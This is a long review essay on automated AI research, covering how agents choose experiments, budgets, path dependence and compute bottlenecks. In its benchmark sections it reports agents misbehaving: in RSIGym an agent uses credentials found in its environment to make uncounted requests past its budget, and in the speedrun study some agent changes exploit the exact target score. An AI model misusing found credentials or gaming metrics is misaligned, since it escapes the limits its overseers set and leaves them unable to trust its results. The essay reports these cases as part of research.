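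Better proxies reduce the need for these confirmation runs. When Wang and colleagues trained small models with ordinary learning rates, even the best of the few top-ranked recipes could have a loss more than 0.25 above that of the true best recipe. With very low learning rates, the gap was much smaller.

A laboratory training one very large model usually doesn't have enough compute to train three full-size candidates, so it has to confirm its choice at an intermediate size. Suppose the final run will take 1,000 units of compute. A new method looks good in small tests but has a 20% chance of being worse at full size, which would waste 300 units. The expected waste is 60 units, so a perfectly reliable confirmation test would be worth running if it used up to 60 units, or 6% of the final run.

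Confirmation runs catch methods that do well only at small scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." But confirmation runs cannot catch methods like B, which do well only at large scale, because those methods never reach them. Successive halving would drop B in the first round, even if it used larger models in each later round.

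To find methods like B, the improver has to promote some candidates that are losing. It could pick a few at random, as EvoAlloc does with its rejects, or pick those whose disadvantage shrinks with size. Measuring that trend by running every candidate at 1 unit as well as 10 adds only 10% to the compute. However, noise makes the trend hard to measure, and fitting curves did not improve the choice of data recipes in *DataDecide*. Selecting by trend makes more sense for new model designs, where there is stronger evidence that candidates improve at different rates with size.

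A confirmation run can also test many changes together, which helps because multiplying their separate gains overstates the combined effect. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together achieved only 7.9. In Patel and Han's experiments, the gains from data and models multiply to about 44, while their combined yearly figure comes to about 15 over the six years. In both cases, a laboratory that multiplied its small-scale results would have expected nearly three times the gain it got.

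## How well do AI agents choose what to test?

A self-improving AI system that can't test everything depends on *research taste*, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running before seeing their results. Several groups have measured this skill in AI agents by giving them a fixed budget and letting them decide how to use it. The best agents now match or beat human experts on small problems with a clear score, but do much worse on open-ended questions.

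### What good choices are worth

Suppose an improver drafts *m* candidates and predicts the value of each, but can test only the one with the highest prediction. If predictions and true values follow bell curves, that candidate beats the average by

gain = *r* × *σ* × 𝔼[*M*ₘ],

where *r* is the correlation between predictions and true values, *σ* is the standard deviation of the true values, and *M*ₘ is the largest of *m* random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of eight draws averages 1.42, so the top prediction lies about 1.42 standard deviations above the average prediction. Only a share *r* of that lead carries over to the true value.

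| Candidates | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43*σ* | 0.85*σ* |
| 16 | 0.53*σ* | 1.06*σ* |
| 64 | 0.70*σ* | 1.41*σ* |
| 270 | 0.85*σ* | 1.71*σ* |

Darzi and colleagues' predictor of code edits achieved a correlation of about 0.3. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the gain from choosing among eight candidates. At 0.3, an improver would have to draft about 270 candidates to gain as much.

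Good predictions also reduce the number of tests needed. An improver that makes no predictions can test three random candidates and keep the best, which gains 0.85*σ* if the tests are accurate. Testing one candidate chosen from eight with *r* = 0.6 therefore gains as much as testing three at random. With *r* = 0.3, it gains less than testing two at random, which gains 0.56*σ*. Saving two tests matters a lot if each is a large training run, but little if each takes five minutes.

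The formula is only a rough guide when most of the value lies in a few rare candidates, because predictions can be fairly accurate overall and still miss those.

### Agents against human experts

*TasteVal* is the most direct test of how well AI agents choose experiments. It measures how much experimental compute a model needs compared with a human expert. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. The tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The experts had the same budget and coding agent as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

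Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). That corresponds to reaching the best expert's final score in about 17 GPU-hours instead of 40. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so the best expert needed less than three GPU-hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and completed the other seven.

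The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can hold because progress within a run usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that ends at 90% of that score has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% better result doubles the multiplier. The three-month figure is the relevant one for how much compute a model saves, but it exaggerates how quickly results are improving.

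Jaffe and Sherburn found that models still judge evidence worse than the experts do. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually tested one change at a time. As a result, the model seldom dropped an idea partway through.

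The models' choices were also unoriginal. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Fable 5.0, compare 540 final submissions with the published literature. It sorted them into tuned versions of known recipes, combinations of known parts, and designs with at least one modified part. It found no truly new component in these submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. It found none in the human submissions either, 92% of which were tuned recipes or combinations. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to invent a new method and prove that it works.

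The models did much worse without a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison favors the experts, who had seen the scoring rule. But a laboratory testing a new training method often has no score that it fully trusts, so the lower figures may be more realistic.

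Splitting the work between a researcher and a coder seems to make little difference. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it only designed experiments and 0.80 when it also ran them. Working alone, it completed about three times as many training runs within the same GPU limit but got no better results. The number of experiments an agent runs is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses its compute.

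### Predicting results before the test

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 completed experiments from four of the tasks, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in that run, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by that average change.

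Predicting that the score would stay the same as last time gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Some error is unavoidable because identical experiments give different results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at around 0.41.

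Prediction is improving slowly. Errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, 90% of the gap won't be closed until 2030. The efficiency multiplier, by contrast, doubles every three months. The two scales aren't comparable, but the difference suggests that models have become more efficient mainly in other ways, such as tuning more skilfully or continuing to find improvements late in a run. If so, better prediction could still save a lot of compute.

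### Picking the next step

Anthropic has measured a similar skill on its own research. It collected 129 moments from working sessions when a researcher had gone in the wrong direction. It asked several models what they would do next, and a judge compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports the Opus 4.5 figure.

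The test includes only moments when a person chose badly, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. Even a second researcher of equal skill would probably improve on the first one's choice at those moments more often than not. If researchers choose well at 80% of decision points, for example, the test covers only the other 20% and doesn't measure how often Claude would have chosen badly where the person chose well.

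The change between models is better evidence, because both were tested on the same biased set. It is about 17 more wins out of 129, which is probably more than chance. A fairer test would sample decisions at random and run both choices, though that would take compute for every comparison.

In Anthropic's 800-hour automated safety project, agents chose whole series of experiments on how to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. According to The Next Web, nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% of the performance lost to the weaker supervision, while two people working for a week recovered 23%. The agents worked many more hours than the two people, and humans had chosen the problem and how to score it. The winning method also failed to carry over to Anthropic's production-scale models. The agents were good at finding methods that scored well, but the score did not predict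 what would work at full scale.

### Open-ended questions

Most AI research has no score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by editing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model trained to work with tables of data becomes inaccurate on new data.

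For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit for its own thinking, and separate credit for GPUs. It could search the web, hand work to other agents and check its remaining budget at any time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They scored the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the detector paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

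The reviewers liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, and the agents handled the engineering with almost no help. The agents did worse at deciding which ideas deserved more compute. On the personality question, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It settled on the first after five hours because a quick test looked promising, and never properly examined the other two. On the detector question, the agent used small tests on artificial data to reject six approaches within 14 hours. It then spent most of the 110 hours left before the original deadline on a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

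An agent that rejects ideas after weak tests can easily discard every good one. Suppose one idea in three is good, and a small test detects a good idea only 30% of the time. With six ideas, there is a 91% chance that at least one is good, but a 53% chance that the agent rejects all six. The agent had the budget for tests that detect good ideas 80% of the time, which would have cut the chance of rejecting all six to about 16%.

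Both agents left most of their thinking budget unused. R&D World reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient, and had encouraged them to spend any remaining budget. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of going back to a different idea.

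Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding scaffold. Unlike Opus 4.8, which stopped exploring too early, GPT-5.6 Sol kept exploring until it could no longer afford to exploit what it had found. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of that time trying different hypotheses and began larger tests of one only when most of the money was gone.

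Two questions and three main runs are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to deliver a paper, so they could not report finding no answer. They had six days, far less than the months the original authors spent, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped because the agents left so much of their budget unused. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

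Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this in the paper and in an accompanying essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and say they would like people who disagree to join future studies. They have also released the reviews and many of the agents' records. The early commitments and unspent budgets are documented and don't depend much on anyone's opinion of the papers. Whether newer models would do the same is an open question.

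### What agents spend on each success

METR's study of the nanoGPT speedrun shows how well agents choose experiments on a problem people have already optimised heavily. METR started six models from the March 2026 record, which had a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on thinking and experiments over five days. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once.

METR reran the agents' solutions many times to remove lucky results, and found that Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. All of the apparent progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made during their runs turned out to be noise. METR estimates that each 1% takes $2,500 of human labour, so $10,000 of human labour would have made training about 4% faster.

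The expenditure horizon, the budget above which human work is better value than an AI agent's, was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Both figures depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR estimated from interviews with two contributors and a language model's analysis of the code.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
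| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which varied the same few settings. The two human contributors told METR they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. They set 25 records between them, so each record took roughly $240 to $320 of compute, including failed attempts. An agent that used its full $10,000 would have spent $7,000 to $9,000 on experiments for a gain that METR equates with one or two human contributions.

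Part of this gap comes from the setup. METR gave the agents constant access to many GPUs and says they probably used them inefficiently. Some of the human records also date from before agents had searched the code for improvements. But the setup alone doesn't easily explain a difference of more than ten times, and one contributor said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The people ran experiments that used little compute, but they spent about 16 hours of labour on each 1% improvement.

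The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge, but described the changes as mostly adjustments to settings that would be less useful for other models. He rejected some ideas because they relied on the exact target score, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached that score.

The results can also be read in different ways on how soon agents run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues read them as showing a plateau in the low thousands of dollars per run, in line with the apple-picking model. METR says the newer models kept improving by a roughly constant amount each time spending doubled. On that description there is no hard limit, but returns still fall steeply because each equal step takes twice as much money as the last. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that Anthropic claims Opus 5,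 which METR did not test, wastes less effort on dead ends. If that is right, it should raise the horizon.

### Measuring results as the budget varies

Comparing different agents can't show how much a larger compute budget helps, because the agents differ in skill as well as in how much compute they use. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a language model with up to 1,000 GPU-hours. The correlation between the hours an agent used and how highly people rated its model was −0.21, which, with ten agents, is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. People preferred the model from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used 19 hours, to those from Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which used about 1,000 each.

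A better method is to keep the agent and the task the same and change only the budget. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment built for this. An agent tries to improve a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, by changing its training data, training settings and scaffold. Every training run, test and call to the model goes through a paid service that checks the remaining budget first and records the cost afterwards, so researchers can set any budget without changing anything else.

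They score each agent by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves,

(*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the smaller model's starting score and *s* its final score, and average this over five benchmarks. Opus 5 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.7% to 50.3%, which is 40% of the possible improvement. Each agent could spend $500 per benchmark, or $2,500 in total.

| Agent | Average share of possible improvement | Spent of $2,500 |
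|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 48% | $1,910 |
| Opus 5.5 | 45% | $2,084 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | $1,096 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | $1,343 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | $862 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21% | $162 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the agents' performance ranking, since the top four rank in a different order by spending. Across all six agents, however, the two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The agents that spent least may have stopped too soon. GPT-6 Sol submitted its work on two benchmarks without completing any test of it. It is also possible that better agents find more experiments worth running.

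To separate these explanations, Meng and colleagues gave Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a budget of $1,000 instead of $500 on two benchmarks. Neither agent spent it all on either benchmark. Three of the four scores rose, but both of Astra's gains were under three percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six points lower. Each result comes from a single run, so these differences could easily be chance.

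Measuring the effect properly would take many runs. If scores at the same budget had a standard deviation of four points and doubling the budget added three points on average, detecting the gain with 80% power would take about 28 runs at each budget. Those runs could cost up to $42,000 in service charges for one agent on one benchmark. The expense may explain why nobody has yet published a reliable curve of results against budget for agents that choose their own experiments.

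In one small case in *RSIGym*, Qwen3.8-27B trained new versions of its own weights and compared them on six tasks. The version it chose scored 75% on those tasks, compared with 58% for the original. On all 37 tasks, its official score was 56.3%, compared with 56.7% for the original. The model had cancelled the full test of the other main version, so it chose between the two using only the six tasks.

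Budgets also work only if agents can't bypass them. In one run, Opus 5 found credentials for its own model in the environment and used them to make 15 requests that the budget did not count. The requests cost only about six cents, but Meng and colleagues stopped the run and excluded it from their results. More uncounted use would make comparisons between budgets unreliable.

### One long run or several short ones

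An agent that commits to its first idea too early might do better if it started over several times. *Infrathon* (2026) tests this on six tasks that involve speeding up AI software. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each used a fixed number of GPU-hours for either one long run or two or four shorter, independent runs, and only the best result counted.

One long run did better than short runs in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. Astra did better with one long run on every task, while Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three tasks, including both that involved optimising a single operator. An agent can build on what it has learned during a long run, but a fresh start lets it escape a bad early choice. Learning seems to matter more on large systems, perhaps because a short run ends before the agent understands the code well enough to change it.

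These tasks have a clear score, so an agent can see when an approach isn't working. Fresh starts may be more valuable on open-ended questions like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the agents kept developing weak ideas for days. Those agents could have handed the question to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and they had the money to do so, but they rarely did.

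## How do early choices lead to lasting differences?

Two copies of the same self-improving system can diverge because they happened to test different ideas first. An early gain may add to every later one. The code, data and records that a system builds for one line of research reduce the compute needed to continue it. The system also gets no evidence for an option it never tests, however good that option is. Other forces make separate systems more alike again, so an early difference may grow, persist or fade.

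### Gains that compound

Suppose loop A improves by 5% per cycle. Loop B spends its first three cycles building better research tools and gains nothing, then improves by 8% per cycle. After *n* cycles, A's ability is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level, and B's is 1.08^(*n*−3) times its starting level.

| Cycles | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
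| 20 | 2.65 | 3.70 |

B overtakes A in the ninth cycle, and its lead keeps growing. A finishes ahead if the budget runs out after eight cycles, and any rule that compares scores after three cycles would drop B. The result depends heavily on B's later growth rate, which nobody knows in advance. If that rate were 6% instead of 8%, B would not overtake A until the nineteenth cycle.

A can still switch to B's plan, but the delay leaves it worse off. If A switches after eight cycles and goes through the same three idle cycles, it reaches 2.95 by cycle 20. After twelve cycles, switching is no longer worthwhile because too few cycles remain to recover the lost time.

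*Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar crossing between two real models. Its agents played chess, Go, Hex and NetHack over repeated rounds. Their weights stayed frozen, but they could save material they had made for later rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol started below Claude Opus 4.8 but improved more and finished higher. This shows that an agent that starts lower can still overtake another, but because the two models are different, it doesn't show that an early choice caused the crossing.

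### Knowledge and tools that fit one direction

Suppose each experiment in a direction reduces the compute needed for the next one there by 5%, because the improver can reuse its code and data, and that these savings stop after 20 experiments. By then a test takes 0.36 units of compute instead of 1, so a single test in a new direction needs about 2.8 times the expected gain to look equally good. But tests in the new direction would also come to need less compute. Over 20 tests, the new direction has to yield only 1.8 times as much gain per test to match the old one, and over 100 tests about 1.2 times. An improver that considers only the next test will therefore stay with its old direction for too long, much as it would put too little into tools that reduce the compute later experiments need.

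*SelfSearch* (2026) offers some evidence of how much a system's own history helps it. Each revised agent reads the records of earlier rounds before making the next edit. Removing these records lowered average success on SWE-bench Verified by 2.1 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Having the original agent do all the editing lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. History therefore helps a little, but the experiment doesn't test whether it would help less after a change of direction.

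A system can also accumulate bad habits. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write notes after each web-browsing task and consult them during later ones. Some tasks asked for the distance between two places. When the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes used the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. This occasionally produced a correct answer, so the agent saved the formula in its notes. This happened by chance at different times, but the earlier the agent saved the formula, the more often it used it afterwards.

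Results from identical runs also tended to differ more when agents kept notes. The spread across three runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, one note-taking method widened the gap between the best and worst run from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points. Three runs give a poor estimate of spread, so the overall count is better evidence than any single comparison.

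### Options that nobody tests

An unlucky start does more lasting harm than a lucky one, because the improver keeps testing a direction that looks good but drops one that looks bad. Suppose a direction yields a useful change 30% of the time, and the improver abandons any direction whose first five tests all fail. It will abandon this one 17% of the time, and the direction's recorded success rate will stay at zero because it is never tested again.

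Many options are never tested. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents tried to improve a language model through further training. Within an hour, all four had picked the same public collection of worked reasoning as their largest source of data, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. None of them ran a controlled comparison with another source, so the run can't confirm whether the collection was an excellent choice. The agents looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets, and by the fourth day all four were refining a single model.

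Language models may narrow a search even when nothing selects for better results. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), models made long chains of edits to programs in a small special-purpose language, without any such selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the edits returned to an earlier program structure. A traditional method from evolutionary computing, which swaps parts of programs at random, did not converge to a comparable degree. Success seems to worsen the problem. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff" in automated research, where a loop's judgement of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate.

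### The Pólya urn

A simple model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how much outcomes can differ by chance alone, even from identical starting points. An urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

The colours represent two equally good research directions, and each draw is a round of funding that always produces one success. The laboratory funds each direction with a probability equal to its share of past successes. If black comes up first, its chance in the next round rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Over many rounds, black's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. One laboratory may end up putting 90% of its budget into black while an identical one puts in 20%.

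The early rounds largely determine the final share. After 100 rounds, the final share is usually within ten percentage points of the current one. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share has a 95% chance of falling between 29% and 71%. A laboratory can therefore limit the role of luck by collecting more results from every research direction before it starts allocating money based on past success.

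The model assumes that the directions are equally good and that funding is exactly proportional. Suppose instead that black succeeds 30% of the time and white 20%, and that only a success adds a ball. Black's share then tends towards 100%, but takes about 3,800 rounds to reach 91% if we ignore luck. Proportional funding eventually corrects an early mistake, but the budget may run out long before then.

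Stronger favouritism removes even that protection. If the laboratory funds two equally good directions in proportion to the *square* of their past successes, one of them eventually receives all the funding. If black wins the first round, white has a 54% chance of never being funded again.

### Lock-in among technologies and inside organisations

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied the same kind of feedback in markets. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models people who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Arthur shows that chance events can lock an economy into one technology, that this technology need not be the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse the outcome. He had already argued in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that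 small events don't always average out over time.

Suppose half of all laboratories prefer method A by 4 points, the other half prefer method B by 4 points, and each adoption of a method makes it 1 point better for everyone. Laboratories choose one at a time, in random order. At first each takes its favourite. Once A is five adoptions ahead, even the laboratories that prefer B do better with A, and B never gains another user. On average, one method wins after 25 choices. Now suppose B improves by 2 points per adoption, which would make it much better than A in the long run. If the first five laboratories all happen to prefer A, which has a 1 in 32 chance, everyone still ends up with A.

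Arthur's model has many separate, self-interested users. A single self-improving system collects the later benefits itself, so it has a reason to develop B while B still looks worse, if it can foresee B's faster improvement. The model also assumes that a technology keeps getting better with use, but the easy improvements in a research direction may run out, which makes the neglected direction more attractive again.

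March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, finds a similar danger inside a single organisation. In one of his two models, members learn from the organisation's shared beliefs, and the organisation revises those beliefs by learning from its members. If everyone adopts the shared beliefs quickly, the differences the organisation could have learned from disappear. In the other model, organisations compete for first place. When there are many rivals, a method that makes results more reliable can lower the chance of coming first, because the winner is usually an organisation with an unusually good result.

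March argues that adaptation tends to improve exploitation faster than exploration, which works well in the short run but is self-destructive in the long run. His two models rest on simple, assumed learning rules, so they show how this can happen but not how often it happens in real organisations. The model of shared beliefs looks relevant to teams of AI agents that work from common notes.

### The hardware lottery

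The best-known historical case from AI research is the late acceptance of neural networks. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. By her account, researchers had backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as early as 1963 and had combined it with convolutional networks for images by 1989. Deep networks gained wide acceptance only decades later.

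Ordinary processors at the time were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Most specialised AI machines favoured LISP and Prolog, the languages of a rival approach based on logical rules. In the 2000s, researchers started training neural networks on GPUs, which were developed for video games and film graphics. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to classify images of cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

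The case of neural networks shows that a good idea can fail repeatedly because the hardware doesn't suit it. Poor hardware delayed neural networks but did not eliminate them, partly because another industry had paid to develop GPUs. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from hardware, since larger training datasets arrived in the same period, and Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines.

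Neural networks now benefit from the same feedback that once held them back. Chip makers design for matrix multiplication because today's models use it, and that makes other approaches harder to test. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, an alternative to transformers that lacks efficient hardware.

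*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can also influence hardware, for instance by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available. But Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. Software is much easier to change, though it can also bias comparisons between model designs. If a self-improving system keeps writing faster code for its current design, every other design will look slower, even if it could have been sped up just as much.

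### What pulls paths together

Separate loops often find the same easy improvements. Suppose, as in the apple-picking model, that each cycle finds 10% of the remaining improvements. After its fifth cycle, a loop with a three-cycle head start has found 41% of all the improvements, while its rival has found 19%. After its thirtieth, the figures are 96% and 94%. Early leads fade under these assumptions, but they persist or grow when gains compound.

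The effects of early choices seem to have faded in *AutoScientists* (2026). Its teams of agents improved the training of a language model in three independent runs that tried ideas in different orders. The final losses were 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, where lower is better. The third run trailed for a long time but caught up after its agents made the model wider.

Different changes can also lead to similar scores. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times for each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs recovered a median of 76% of the original score. This is evidence about single steps, because each prompt already contained results from earlier in the search.

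Copying closes gaps faster. If loop A learns B's method after twelve cycles and can skip the three idle ones, it reaches 3.32 by cycle 20. B's lead is then 11%, compared with 39% if A had never copied. However, copying can also lead every loop to the same mediocre solution. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) examined a campaign of 10,000 experiments in which agents saw a shared leaderboard. On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, the difference between two agents jumped to 0.48 when the second one started, then shrank to about 0.13 as both settled on the same underlying model. Variety recovered after "diversity budgets" pushed the agents to explore again.

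Some systems try to detect when their search is narrowing. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that can rewrite its own search procedure. They warn that a strategy with rapid early gains often concentrates later work in a narrow family of solutions. To counter this, the agent could, for example, build a tool that shows how much effort each family has received, then change its selection rule to favour promising families it has neglected. An archive of past versions helps because it keeps those families available.

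The most thorough test of restarts is in *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026). They ran the same agent eight times on a programming contest problem, and the runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The gaps remained after much more compute. When a language model grouped the submitted programs by approach, each run's programs mostly stayed in one region, which the paper calls an "idea basin".

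Their remedy starts with four agents and continues from the best one. At one third and two thirds of the budget, four new agents start from the current best agent's files with an empty conversation history, and the method continues from the best of the four. Each of these trials gets about 6% of the budget, so over half of the total goes to trials that the method discards. Even so, the method scored 0.78 on average over 13 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same total budget, one uninterrupted run scored 0.47, and the best of four shorter independent runs scored 0.54.

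Most of the new agents may still stay close to the leader's approach. In one case on a shape-packing problem, three of the four barely moved from it, while the fourth switched to a different approach at once and later reached a much better score. Clearing the history and branching each helped on its own. On 11 of the tasks, an ordinary run scored 0.45, clearing alone 0.55, branching alone 0.57 and the two together 0.71. The gain from clearing alone suggests that an agent's record of its own reasoning helps keep it on its old path, which fits with agents settling on a research direction within hours. Restarts also made final scores less variable on 10 of the 13 tasks, so they reduced the role of early luck as well as raising the average.

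### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run one self-improvement loop repeatedly from the same starting point and deliberately assigned the first choices in each run. Cai and colleagues' eight runs come close, but their agent improves solutions to a problem rather than itself, and chance determined how each run began.

Ye and colleagues varied the order of tasks. In the usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, one note-taking method raised success by 1.5 percentage points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. With shuffled tasks, it lowered success by 4.5 points. The order of experience can therefore matter a great deal. But shuffling changes the whole sequence, and the researchers measured success over all the tasks, so the result can't show whether a difference in the first few steps lasts.

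Variation between ordinary runs is weaker evidence because it mixes the effect of the first choice with all the luck that follows. If *F* is the final score and *c* the first choice, the variance of the final score splits into two parts:

Var(*F*) = Var(𝔼[*F* | *c*]) + 𝔼[Var(*F* | *c*)].

The left term of the sum is the effect of the first choice, and the right term is the variation among runs with the same first choice. With eight runs that all begin differently, we can measure only the total. Grouping the runs afterwards by how they began doesn't fully solve this, because the same early plan may have produced both the first choice and the later ones.

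How much runs differ also depends on the task. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size and found that runs differed most when a model achieved about half of what a strong conventional solver could. Runs agreed when the puzzle was very easy or far too hard. Three runs that finish close together, as in *AutoScientists*, may therefore reflect the task as much as the importance of early choices.

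Biologists use a better method, in which they freeze samples of an evolving bacterial population, then restart evolution many times from different samples to see when an outcome became likely. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, applied this method to programs that evolve by random mutation, without a language model. Only 3 of 1,000 populations solved their problem. The researchers restarted each of these populations 100 times from every generation up to its solution.

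In one population, the chance of eventual success jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, but the best score stayed at 75%, so tracking it would not have revealed the jump. The researchers chose populations that had succeeded, so the chance had to rise at some point, but it could have risen gradually or along with the score. In another population, the chance fell for a time.

The same experiment on a language-model agent needs saved copies of the agent's full state, because restarting from the beginning won't reproduce the run. *AgentGA* (2026) notes that its model calls have no fixed random seed, so the same starting point can lead to different results. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes software that records every step and lets researchers branch a run at any point without rerunning the earlier steps, but it doesn't measure any self-improving agents.

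A simple experiment would assign four different first choices and run the system eight times with each. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost $22,000, so 32 runs would cost about $700,000. A SIFT search on Polyglot cost about $34, so 32 searches would cost about $1,100.

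## Does a fixed supply of compute stop progress from accelerating?

An AI system that improves its own algorithms can do more thinking on the same chips, but it can't necessarily run more experiments. According to the *compute bottleneck* argument, a shortage of experiments eventually cancels the benefit of the extra thinking. How soon that happens depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, and published estimates of this differ so widely that they support opposite conclusions.

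### A production function for research

Economists often model output with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

*Y* = [*αK^ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L^ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

For AI research, *Y* is the pace at which algorithms improve, *K* is experimental compute, and *L* is research labour, whether from people or AI. All three equal 1 today. *α* is the weight on compute, and *ρ* determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is 0, the function becomes *K^α* × *L*^(1−*α*). With equal weights, this is the square-root model of thinking and testing. If *ρ* is below 0, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can raise *Y*.

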